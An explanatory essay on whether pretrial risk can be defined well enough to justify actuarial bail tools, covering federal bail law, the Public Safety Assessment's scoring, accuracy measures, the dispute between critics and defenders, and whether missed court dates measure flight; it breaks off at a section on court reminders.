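# Can Pretrial Risk Be Defined Well Enough to Justify Actuarial Tools in Bail Decisions?

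## What does a judge decide before trial, and what does a risk tool add?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on pretrial risk, the chance that a person released before trial will flee or do serious harm. Judges have traditionally estimated that chance from the charge, the person's record and their own experience. Many courts now also give judges a score from an actuarial tool, based on how often people with similar records missed court or were arrested again in past data. Defenders of the tools consider a score a fairer basis for the decision than how much money the person has. Some scholars and advocates respond that every workable way of defining and measuring pretrial risk has drawbacks so serious that courts should abandon the scores.

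### The law of the first decision

The judge has four broad options. Release on recognizance lets the person go home on a promise to return to court, with no money required. Release on conditions adds duties, such as regular check-ins, a curfew or an order to stay away from the alleged victim. Money bail lets the person out only if they pay a set sum or post a bond for it. Preventive detention keeps the person in jail because of what they might do if released.

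Federal law ranks these options in *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a part of the United States Code that comes mostly from the Bail Reform Act of 1984. A federal judge must start with release on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which the person owes only after failing to return. The judge may go further only on finding that such release will not "reasonably assure" the person's appearance or will endanger someone. Even then, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that would reasonably assure appearance and safety, and may not set a sum that keeps the person in jail because they cannot pay it.

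Detention is the last option and requires a hearing. Prosecutors can ask for one only in certain cases, including crimes of violence, offenses that carry a life sentence, serious drug offenses, and cases with a serious risk of flight or of threats to witnesses. The accused has a right to a lawyer and may testify and cross-examine witnesses. A finding that no condition would keep the community safe requires clear and convincing evidence, although for some charges the law presumes this unless the accused rebuts it. The judge weighs the nature of the offense, the strength of the evidence, the person's family ties, work, finances, criminal history and record of appearing in court, and how serious a danger release would pose. Under the same section, none of these rules limits the presumption of innocence.

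The power to jail people before trial for their dangerousness was controversial when Congress created it in the Bail Reform Act of 1984. The Bail Reform Act of 1966 had aimed to stop courts from holding people needlessly because of their finances, while the 1984 Act was a reaction to crimes by people on release. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 1984 Act by six votes to three. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, argued that the government may not imprison someone for crimes he has yet to commit. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that such detention is regulation, not punishment, and that the Constitution's ban on excessive bail does not limit judges to considering flight risk. He also repeated the Court's earlier remark that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future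 criminal conduct".

The ruling is narrower than that remark, which appeals to anyone who wants to give judges predictions. The Court relied on the Act's safeguards, which limited detention to serious charges and required a full hearing and strong proof of an "identified and articulable threat". It also wrote that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial the carefully limited exception, a sentence opponents of detention like to quote. Justice Marshall, in dissent, thought the exception incompatible with the presumption of innocence because the Act let the government jail a legally innocent person for crimes unrelated to the pending charge.

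States write their own bail rules, and the first decision can be very different from the federal hearing. In the four Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Triage Score*, the judge made it alone, from a file containing the charges, an officer's sworn paragraph or two about the arrest, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in some cases, a risk score. The prosecutor, defense lawyer and accused did not speak. When a judge has so little information, a score may be a large part of it.

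### What detention costs, and why reformers wanted a number

In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) separated the effect of detention from differences between defendants by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges detain more than others. Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. It had no net effect on future crime and reduced formal employment. Reviewing the wider literature in *The US Pretrial System* (2021), Dobbie and Yang accept that detained people miss fewer court dates but judge this benefit too small to justify the economic harm. They also find that the harms fall disproportionately on Black and Hispanic people, by more than differences in pretrial misconduct can explain.

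Some of those who pay these costs never face a trial at all. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, according to a summary in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices*, judges granted 60 percent of prosecutors' detention motions, and 43 percent of the people in those cases later had their charges dismissed or never prosecuted. In 37 percent of the granted cases the charges fell away only after a median of 120 days in jail. (A dropped case does not show that the person was harmless, of course, since witnesses disappear and evidence fails for many reasons.)

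Money bail also sorts people by wealth. Many courts have used a bail schedule, a list that attaches a sum to each charge. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) argued that under this arrangement, low-risk people who cannot pay stay in jail for long periods, while high-risk people are often released. The foundation proposed that judges look mainly at the individual's risk and less at the charge, and it paid researchers to build a tool to help. Bail reformers still make much the same case. Lisel Petis, in the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), wants states to replace charge-based schedules with individual review supported by a validated risk assessment, as long as the assessment is never the sole basis for detention.

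Reformers usually argued against money bail and for risk scores together, but someone can accept that a bail schedule is a bad way to choose whom to jail and still doubt that a risk score is a good one.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The foundation's tool, the Public Safety Assessment or PSA, is now widely used and, unusually, has a public formula. Its developers searched past case records for the facts that best predicted trouble among released people. The foundation said the data set contained 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, while a later study, *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, reports about 750,000. The developers chose nine factors. These exclude race. They also exclude employment, family ties, housing and the strength of the evidence, several of which federal law tells a judge to consider.

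Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a national initiative that helps courts use the tool, defines the tool's three results in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). "Failure to appear" means that the person misses a pretrial hearing and the court issues a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" covers any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. "New violent criminal arrest" is the same for violent offenses. None of these is quite what the law means by flight or danger, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

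Each factor adds points to one or more of the results:

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
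| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) |
| Missed pretrial hearings, past two years | 2 (one), 4 (two or more) | 1 (one), 2 (two or more) | – |
| Missed pretrial hearing, over two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Fixed tables then convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. For failure to appear, 0 points become a 1, 1 point a 2, 2 points a 3, 3 or 4 points a 4, 5 or 6 points a 5, and 7 points a 6. For new arrest, 0 points become a 1, 1 or 2 points a 2, 3 or 4 points a 3, 5 or 6 points a 4, 7 or 8 points a 5, and 9 to 13 points a 6. The third total gives only a yes or no result, with 4 or more points raising a "violence flag".

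In an invented example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a drug possession charge pending, has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and missed a hearing eight months ago. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never been sentenced to jail.

- **Failure to appear:** 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing make 4, which converts to a score of 4.
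- **New arrest:** 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing make 7, which converts to a score of 5.
- **New violent arrest:** 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction make 2, so he gets no flag.

Small changes in his circumstances would change his score considerably. If he had been 23, his new-arrest score would have been 4. If prosecutors had dropped the drug charge the day before, it would have been 3, even though his conduct was the same. A person with no record and no pending case who faces a grave violent charge gets at most 3 points on the violence total and so never gets the flag, which may surprise people who expect a safety tool to react to serious charges.

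The PSA's scoring is simple arithmetic. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that most risk instruments in criminal justice still use classical statistics rather than machine learning, and that the PSA's weights appear to be rounded results of a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of an event. Staff could calculate the scores by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids this to avoid errors. It also requires staff to report the three results separately and show the judge the answer on each of the nine factors.

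### From scores to a recommendation

The scores do not specify what a judge should do, so each jurisdiction draws up its own decision-making framework, also known as a release conditions matrix. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, local judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and others draw a grid with the failure-to-appear score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. They write a release level in each box, and a second table lists what each level involves. Level 1 is ordinarily release on recognizance, and higher levels bring more frequent reporting or closer monitoring. Under the Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* for Davis County, everyone gets a court reminder at least two days ahead, and people at levels 4 and 5 get extra reminders or other help.

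So the shoplifting suspect would score 4 and 5 in every county that uses the PSA, but each county decides what happens to him as a result. A county with a well-staffed pretrial office might have him report every week, and a county without one might send him text messages. The *Guide* acknowledges that counties first make this choice with incomplete information. In the places where researchers developed the tool, people who scored 1 on both scales succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but a new county does not know its own rates until it has used the scores for a while.

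The grid also needs exceptions. The *Guide* gives the example of a first-time defendant with a first-degree violent charge, whom the scores would place at the lowest level. It notes that many jurisdictions add instructions to treat certain charges more strictly, and advises them to keep such exceptions few so that they don't become the rule.

The matrix does not include detention. According to the *Guide*, whether to detain someone is a legal question for a hearing, and the matrix applies only after the judge has decided on release. The Arnold Foundation described a larger role in 2016, when it hoped that a risk-based approach would help keep in jail the small number of people who need to be there. Petis would also let judges use an assessment to help identify people who might need detention. Supporters of the tools therefore do not all defend the same use, and an objection that is strong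 against one use may be weak against another.

### How to measure whether a tool works

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, scores each from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, and waits to see who fails to appear. These numbers are invented.

| Score | People released | Missed a court date | Share who missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 2 | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| 3 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 4 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
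| 5 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 6 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The **base rate** is how common the outcome is in the whole group, here 15 percent. The **cut-off** is the score at which the court starts to treat someone as high risk. If the court sets it at 4, it flags 300 people, of whom 75 miss a court date.

The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, here 75 of 300, or 25 percent. The other 225 "high-risk" people came to every hearing. The **false positive rate** is the share of people who came to every hearing that the tool flagged, here 225 of 850, or 26.5 percent. Readers often confuse the two measures because both involve the same 225 people, who make up 75 percent of those flagged but only 26.5 percent of those who came to every hearing. Critics tend to cite the 75 percent and defenders the 26.5 percent, and both figures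 are correct.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The tool classifies 700 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would classify 850 correctly.

Raising the cut-off wrongly flags fewer people who would have come to court, but it misses more of those who won't. With a cut-off of 5, the court flags 150 people, 30 percent of whom miss a date. The false positive rate falls to about 12 percent, but 105 of the 150 people who miss court go unflagged. With a cut-off of 3, the court catches 105 of the 150 but wrongly flags nearly half of those who would have come anyway. Statistics alone can't determine which cut-off is better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative because it depends on how bad one thinks each error is.

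A tool is **calibrated** if a given score indicates the same risk in every group. In the example, people who score 4 would miss court about 20 percent of the time whether they are men or women, Black or white. The word is also used more loosely for a tool whose predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that few validation studies report calibration measures.

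The **AUC** (area under the curve) measures ranking and needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed a court date has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented table has an AUC of 0.66, which is realistic, since a review of six pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Such a tool ranks people better than chance, but even at the top score in the table, 60 percent of people came to court.

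Judges may never see a table like this one. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, complain that many tools give judges a label such as "high risk" instead of a probability, and cite research in which mock jurors greatly overestimated the probabilities behind such labels. They also stress that a tool groups each defendant with people who have similar records and has no access to the facts that set the defendant apart. Lawyers have to supply those facts, and they cannot do so when the judge decides on paper.

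### How many courts use the tools

The best current figures on adoption are for the PSA. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA*, a list with entries up to 2026, shows four states that adopted the tool statewide (Kentucky in 2013, Arizona and New Jersey in 2017, Utah in 2018) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere. The 148 include the counties that contain Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, as well as 30 places in New Mexico, 13 of which joined in 2025. The list gives a starting year for each place but doesn't show how much weight the judges there give to the scores.

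Counts that cover all risk tools are older or vaguer. *Where Are Risk Assessments Being Used?*, an undated national count, found that 11 entire states and 178 counties elsewhere used one of the common national tools. Several states and more than 50 counties had built their own.

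## Who says pretrial risk cannot be defined well enough, and what exactly do they claim?

As actuarial tools spread, some scholars and civil rights groups concluded that none could be good enough. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives this view in its most general form, reporting that some advocates and scholars expect "any feasible formalization" of pretrial risk to have drawbacks serious enough to cast doubt on using actuarial methods at all.

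A formalization is the set of choices that turns an idea such as pretrial risk into something a tool can compute. The word "feasible" limits the claim to the records that courts and police keep now, so better records could weaken it. Abebe and colleagues mention activists who object to the tools and are also trying to produce new data, such as evidence of an accused person's community support.

The six researchers report this position without adopting it. They argue that having to formalize a problem can help critics. A law can tell judges to consider danger without defining it, but whoever builds a tool has to write down what counts as danger, and others can then object to that definition.

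### The works behind the claim

Abebe and colleagues cite four works for the position, and the four make different arguments.

*Layers of Bias* (Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues, 2019) sorts the disputes about risk assessment in criminal justice into three layers. The top layer is the statistical measures of fairness, which involve trade-offs with one another. The second is the data, which comes from a racially biased system and can distort both the scores and the outcomes that researchers check them against. The bottom layer is the question of whether it is fair to make decisions about an individual on the basis of a group. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so Eckhouse and colleagues argue that passing every statistical test of fairness proves nothing if the data is bad. Their argument comes close to covering every feasible tool, since anyone who built one today would have to use much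 the same records, but it is about fairness more than definition.

John Logan Koepke and David Robinson's *Danger Ahead* (2018) does address how pretrial risk is defined. Abebe and colleagues cite it for the point that a bail judge should worry about whether someone will abscond or violently hurt another person, while the tools forecast broader and often milder events, such as a missed appointment. A high score therefore exaggerates the danger. Robinson and Koepke's later brief, *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), adds that the tools are trained on data from years when few courts sent reminders or helped with transport, so they may overstate the risk of someone who would get that help now.

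The law professor Sandra Mayson offers only limited support for giving up the tools. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she accepts that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that those risks cannot justify state coercion. But she discusses rejecting algorithms under the heading "No easy fixes", because she thinks the problem lies in prediction by any method.

The remaining citation is a 2018 civil rights statement that Robinson and Koepke helped to research and develop. Robinson is also one of the six researchers who cite it, which means that one of the six helped produce two of their four sources. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but the scholarly agreement is narrower than four citations would suggest.

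### How the position hardened

In May 2017, four national organizations of public defenders and defense lawyers issued a joint statement supporting pretrial risk tools. Robinson and Koepke quote the phrase "necessary component of a fair pretrial release system" from it.

In November 2017, eleven researchers at Harvard and MIT, including the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Ronald Rivest, wrote to legislators about a Massachusetts senate bill that would have required an actuarial tool. In *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017), they granted that such tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and could sometimes do better than the status quo. They objected that the state was moving too fast. The bill had a single sentence on eliminating bias, and they wanted the state to study the tools before requiring one. They also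 asked for regular local testing, outside oversight, and separate treatment of missing a hearing, leaving the area and committing a new crime. These requests make sense only if a good enough tool might exist.

The civil rights statement, *Pretrial Risk Assessments* from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, followed on July 30, 2018. Its 119 signers, from the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union to local bail funds, call on jurisdictions to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using the tools. They also set out six principles for places that use the tools anyway. For example, a tool must never recommend detention, and defense lawyers must be able to inspect and challenge it. If a tool does not measurably reduce the number of people detained, the court should stop using it until someone has recalibrated it. The signers also suggest that a tool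 need not forecast arrests at all, which they think would relieve the worst of the bias. They present these principles as a way to limit harm, but the principles also describe a better formalization, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every feasible one is beyond repair.

Researchers took a harder line in 2019, when Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle gathered 27 signatures for *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, a statement sent to officials in several states. The version sent to an Illinois court commission, dated June 30, carries 18 names. Four of those signers (Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Joichi Ito and Jonathan Zittrain) had signed the Massachusetts letter less than two years before. They now wrote that the technical problems "cannot be resolved" and recommended other reforms.

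Not all the reasons given in *Technical Flaws* support a conclusion that strong. It argues that the tools measure the wrong outcomes, cannot tell people apart by their risk of violence, and learn from racially distorted records. It argues that no technical repair is possible only for the problem with the records. On violence, it says there is no statistical remedy "at present", and on the choice of outcome, it mostly describes what many existing tools do. It also objects that most tools are proprietary, but the PSA is not.

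In January 2020 the Ohio Supreme Court voted five to two to drop a proposal that every judge in the state receive a risk assessment tool, according to The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore nonprofit, had been one of the tools' most important backers and had helped them spread to most states, as Simonite reported in *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (2020). On February 7 the institute announced in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) that the tools could no longer be part of its program.

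The Institute mainly objected that the tools derive from data that reflects structural racism, whatever their "science, brand, or age". Its practical reason was that some places that followed its advice had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The Institute had always opposed using scores to decide on detention. It now also opposed using them to set conditions of release such as check-ins or curfews, the only use for which the PSA's matrix is meant.

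The Institute made definition a prominent objection only in its longer paper of November 2020. *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* objects that tools count missed hearings instead of flight, and mostly count arrests of any kind instead of violence. It adds that even a tool rebuilt to predict willful flight could not do so accurately enough to justify restricting anyone's liberty. Few critics have made this claim about every feasible tool so plainly. The paper also concedes an important point, that judges who weigh the same facts subjectively "will only reproduce these effects in a less transparent manner".

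### The reply to the Institute

The criminologist James Austin, the psychologist Sarah Desmarais and the law professor John Monahan answered in an open letter. Eighteen others endorsed it, including Mayson and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The letter appears in full in the Utah Judicial Council's *Standing Committee on Pretrial Release and Supervision Meeting Agenda* (2021).

The three shared the Institute's aims, including a narrow use of detention and more help for people awaiting trial, but disagreed with it about what would happen without the tools. They wrote that judges have to assess risk in any case, usually within a few minutes and from the same biased records, and that a tool at least shows how much weight each fact gets. They therefore argued that a tool should have to improve on unaided human judgment, not be perfect. They also asked what a bail hearing would consider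 if charges and criminal history were too biased to use.

They agreed that no tool should decide a case alone, that reports to judges should give the chance of success, and that "failure to appear" needs a better definition. But they wrongly claimed that the Institute's charge of racial bias relied on a single study, the news organization ProPublica's analysis of a commercial tool called COMPAS in one Florida county. The Institute's November paper does not list that analysis among its sources, and it cites a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City.

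In the journal version, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021), Desmarais, Monahan and Austin concede that courts should stop using the tools if the evidence confirmed the critics' concerns and nobody could remedy them. Their argument doesn't require this concession, because by their own standard an incurable flaw in the tools would be decisive only if judges did not share it. Desmarais has an interest in the outcome, since she has developed risk assessment tools herself. In a separate reply to critics, *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, she urged researchers to improve the tools rather than dismiss them for being imperfect.

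Neither side seems to have moved much since. The Institute's website still offers *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, the professional body for the offices that supervise released people, holds in a review updated in January 2024 that most studies found no bias in the tools (NAPSA, 2024). Courts have mostly sided with the defenders, or at least have not acted on the critics' advice. Utah's pretrial committee put both the Institute's paper and the open letter on its October 2021 agenda, but the state still uses the PSA, which was continuing to spread to new places in 2025.

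### What a tool's designers have to choose

To show that every feasible formalization fails, a critic has to consider the whole range of possible ones. Whoever builds a tool must settle at least the following points:

- Which outcome to predict, such as flight, any missed hearing, any arrest or a violent arrest.
- Which records show that the outcome happened. Arrests are the usual answer, but Desmarais and colleagues suggest also using charges, convictions or people's own reports, especially for serious crimes.
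- Which past cases to learn from. New York City redesigned its tool on cases from 2009 to 2015, although courts have held some of the city's arrest practices in those years unconstitutional, as Robinson and Koepke point out.
- Which facts about the person to use. In 2017 California legislators were considering a bill to exclude housing and employment, because both are strong proxies for race and class.
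- How long to watch. Desmarais and colleagues warn that a test which counts crimes committed after the case has ended cannot show how well a tool predicts pretrial behavior.
- Where to draw the lines between risk levels, and what to call each level. The Massachusetts letter describes this as "a matter of policy, not math".
- What the court should do at each level.

The Institute's November paper compares the output of several tools. It reports success rates for Colorado and New York City, which the table below converts to failure rates.

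| Tool | Outcome | Rate in lowest-risk group | Rate in highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Missed court date | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Federal courts | Arrest for a violent offense | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| PSA, on Kentucky data | Missed court date | 7.5% | 32.1% |
| PSA, on Kentucky data | Any new arrest | 3.9% | 26.3% |
| Colorado | Missed court date | 5% | 49% |
| Colorado | Any new criminal filing | 9% | 42% |
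| New York City | Missed court date | 7–18% | 37–58% |
| Virginia | Missed court date or arrest, combined | 6.1% | 37.1% |
| Ohio | Missed court date or arrest, combined | 5% | 29% |

By these figures, the highest-risk group in the federal courts misses court slightly less often than Colorado's lowest-risk group. Part of the gap must come from differences in who gets arrested and released in each place. Even so, a judge learns very little from the words "high risk" alone. *Technical Flaws* reports that Colorado's "public safety" outcome even includes traffic stops and municipal offenses.

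The Institute treats this variety as a defect, since two similar people a few miles apart can get different treatment. But the variety also means that a fault in Colorado's definition of public safety is not evidence about a tool with a narrower definition, so it cannot by itself support the claim about every feasible tool.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

The critics make three claims, often in the same paragraph:

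1. Today's tools have serious flaws.
2. Every tool that anyone could build from the available data would have serious flaws.
3. Courts should therefore use no tool.

Almost everyone, including Desmarais and her co-authors, accepts some version of the claim about today's tools. To support the claim about every feasible tool, a critic must find a flaw in something all possible designs share, usually the arrest and court records.

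Neither claim is enough to establish that courts should use no tool, because whether to abandon even a seriously flawed tool depends on what would replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges who follow the best feasible tool would needlessly jail 60 of every 1,000 people arrested. If judges without a tool would needlessly jail 90, abandoning the tool would needlessly jail 30 more people. If a law that releases nearly everyone automatically would needlessly jail only 20, keeping the tool would needlessly jail 40 more. A full comparison would also count the people whom each method releases and who then hurt someone.

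The view that courts should not use actuarial tools in bail decisions at all therefore also needs the premise that whatever replaces them will do better. Among its supporters, Robinson and Koepke propose a system in which simple rules release most people automatically, a careful hearing decides on conditions for most of the rest, and only a small group facing serious charges can be detained, after a fuller hearing with strong safeguards. Courts would also provide reminders, transport and childcare. Robinson and Koepke admit that these measures, like any others, could have unintended results.

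But a court that drops its tool may not get that system. Insha Rahman of the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organization, told The Appeal that a place without a tool can still jail too many people and treat racial groups very differently, because judges have so much discretion. Desmarais and colleagues similarly argue that most state laws and bail schedules would still require judges to consider charges and criminal history.

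Advocates answer that they fear adopting tools uses up energy for reform that could have gone into better changes, according to Robinson and Koepke. If that is right, a tool makes the better replacement less likely, and a fair comparison should count that against the tool. But this is a claim about politics, and facts about how well anyone can define risk would not settle it. Robinson and Koepke also note that some opponents of the tools would accept a package of reforms that included one.

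One could try to avoid the comparison by arguing that it is wrong to restrict a person's liberty on the basis of group statistics, whatever the alternative. Eckhouse and colleagues raise this possibility in the bottom layer of their scheme. But the argument works only if a judge who reasons from experience with similar defendants is doing something importantly different.

### Which predictions does an objection count against?

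The missing premise is a reason to ask whether each objection counts against one tool, any feasible tool, or all predictions, including a judge's.

| The objection counts against | Example | What it supports, if sound |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | The defense cannot inspect the formula | Choosing or building a better tool |
| Any feasible tool | Available court data does not separate flight from other missed hearings, but a judge could ask the person | Abandoning tools, if judges do ask |
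| All prediction | When groups have different base rates, even a well-calibrated method makes different errors for each | Relying less on prediction, whoever makes it |

The answer may depend on the court. A judge who questions the accused can learn that they missed a hearing because a bus broke down. Judges don't have this advantage over a tool when they decide from a file, as they did in the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied.

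Objections that apply to all prediction are the easiest to misuse. Abebe and colleagues stress that the base-rate result also limits decisions involving human judgment, so it gives no reason to prefer a judge's estimate to a tool's. It could be a reason to adopt rules that require no estimate about the individual, such as automatic release for misdemeanors, though whoever decides which charges qualify is still making a rough prediction about groups.

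Some objections apply to both tools and judges, but not equally. Biased arrest records, for example, affect both a formula and a judge who reads the same file. The judge might discount an old arrest from a heavily policed neighborhood, or might give it far more weight than a formula would. Only evidence about how judges decide can show which is more common.

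## Do missed court dates measure the risk of flight?

Pretrial tools count recorded missed court dates, whatever the reason. Bail law is often concerned with the narrower risk of flight, which means deliberately avoiding prosecution, for example by leaving the area. Critics argue that a tool built on missed dates gives a judge very little information about flight.

Missing court is different from fleeing, but the difference is easy to overstate. The law professor Lauryn Gouldin notes in *Defining Flight Risk* (2018) that statutes often tell judges to predict whether a person will appear, and that federal law and some state laws refer to both flight and nonappearance without defining either. A score for missed dates is therefore relevant to deciding what conditions would get the person back to court. It is much less relevant when a federal prosecutor seeks a detention hearing on the ground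 of flight, because the prosecutor must point to a serious risk that the person will flee, and a habit of missing hearings is weak evidence of that.

So the objection matters less when a court uses scores to choose between text messages and weekly check-ins than when it uses them to decide whom to jail. The second use seems to be common. In a 2019 survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, 73 percent of counties with a tool reported using it to decide between release and detention.

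### Three ways to miss court

Gouldin divides missed appearances into three groups. "True flight" covers people who leave the jurisdiction. "Local absconding" covers people who stay but hide, for instance by avoiding jobs and public benefits that would reveal where they are. "Low-cost nonappearance" covers everyone else. These people forgot the date or never knew it, fell ill, could not get time off work, had no childcare or transport, or could not afford fees due at the courthouse.

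The groups need different responses. Bringing someone back from another state costs so much that many jurisdictions don't try, particularly when the charge is minor. Local absconders are cheaper to find, but a reminder is unlikely to bring them in. People in the low-cost group are often at home or at work, and a phone call may be enough. Gouldin cites a study in which courts resolved over half of missed appearances by postponing the case by a week and telling the person the new date.

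Gouldin considers how long an absence lasts and how much it costs to find the person, as well as intent, because intent alone does not separate the low-cost group from absconders. Someone who deliberately skips a hearing to keep a job belongs in the low-cost group, while someone who skips it to escape prosecution is an absconder. But Gouldin also lists fear of punishment among the low-cost reasons, and it is hard to say when a frightened person who stays at home for three months has become an absconder.

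The PSA treats all these people alike, and it can rank them in the wrong order for flight. Suppose one defendant faces a large fraud charge, has a foreign passport and savings abroad, and has never been in trouble before. She gets no points for failure to appear and therefore the lowest score, 1. Another has an old shoplifting conviction and missed two hearings last year because he could not find childcare. He gets 5 points and a score of 5. He may well be more likely to miss a court date, but she seems more likely to flee, since people usually need money to do so.

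Flight probably accounts for a small share of missed court dates. Among felony defendants released before trial in 2009, 17 percent missed at least one date, according to federal figures that Gouldin cites. Most of them returned within a year, and 3 percent of all those released had not returned by then. The Pretrial Justice Institute uses the 3 percent to show that flight is rare. But the figure is not a flight rate, because it includes people who stayed at home while nobody looked for them and leaves out people who fled and were caught within the year.

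If missed dates mostly reflected flight, one would also expect them to become more common as the possible sentence gets longer. In 2009 the rate was 5 percent for released murder defendants and 28 percent for people charged with stealing vehicles. (Judges presumably release only the most reliable murder defendants, so the comparison is no more than suggestive.)

Gouldin gives several reasons why designers used missed court dates anyway. Courts already log them, so the data are easy to get. The category is also broad, which makes it easier to predict and lets designers report better results. But courts log missed dates inconsistently. Some record a failure to appear as soon as a person doesn't show up, while others call the family first and record nothing unless a judge issues a warrant. Two people who behaved identically can therefore get different scores from the same formula.

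### Why combined scores make it harder to choose a remedy

Some tools, including Virginia's and Ohio's, merge missed dates and new arrests into a single chance of "pretrial failure". Suppose two people each have a 30 percent chance of failure, nearly all of it from missed hearings for one and from new arrests for the other. The first needs reminders, a ride or a more convenient hearing time. The second might need a curfew or an order to stay away from someone. *Technical Flaws* contrasts these two kinds of remedy. A judge who sees only "30 percent" can't tell which kind to order and may order both.

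The merged figure can also make each risk look larger than it is. Gouldin's earlier article, *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (2016), warns that judges may overestimate both. A judge worried mainly about safety, for example, could read the whole 30 percent as danger.

Designers can fix this by reporting the two risks separately, as the PSA does. When researchers published their case against the tools in 2019, Sarah Desmarais, Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin replied that many tools already separate flight from danger, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Flawed*. The objection to merged scores therefore doesn't apply to every feasible tool. But the separate score in those tools estimates the chance of a missed court date, and calling it "flight risk" again confuses missing court with fleeing.

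### What an AUC of 0.644 means for one person

The tools are only modestly accurate even at predicting missed court dates. The Pretrial Justice Institute cites a 2018 study of the PSA in Kentucky that found an AUC of 0.644 for failure to appear. This means that if one person who missed a date and one who did not are picked at random, the one who missed has the higher risk score about 64 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The Institute says that many disciplines consider anything below 0.7 poor, although some criminal justice researchers accept 0.64.

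This does not mean that a flagged person has a 64 percent chance of missing court. An AUC describes pairs of people, and for one person the judge needs the rate among people with the same score. By the Kentucky rates in the Institute's comparison of tools, someone with the top score (32 percent) is about four times as likely to miss court as someone with the bottom score (7.5 percent), and is still more likely than not to attend every hearing. If the national felony figures for 2009 applied to the top group, only about 6 in 100 would still be missing after a year, and some of those would be at home. (This is a rough guess, of course, since it mixes two sets of data.)

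The Institute also uses the 0.644 to argue that even a rebuilt tool could not predict willful flight well enough. The figure doesn't support that claim, because it measures how well the PSA predicts missed dates. A tool built to predict flight might do worse, because courts record flight so poorly. It might also do better, since a foreign bank account may predict flight more accurately than an old missed hearing predicts another.

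### What happens when courts send reminders

If many people miss court without meaning to avoid it, reminders should get more of them to appear. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested this in New York City on people summoned for low-level offenses.

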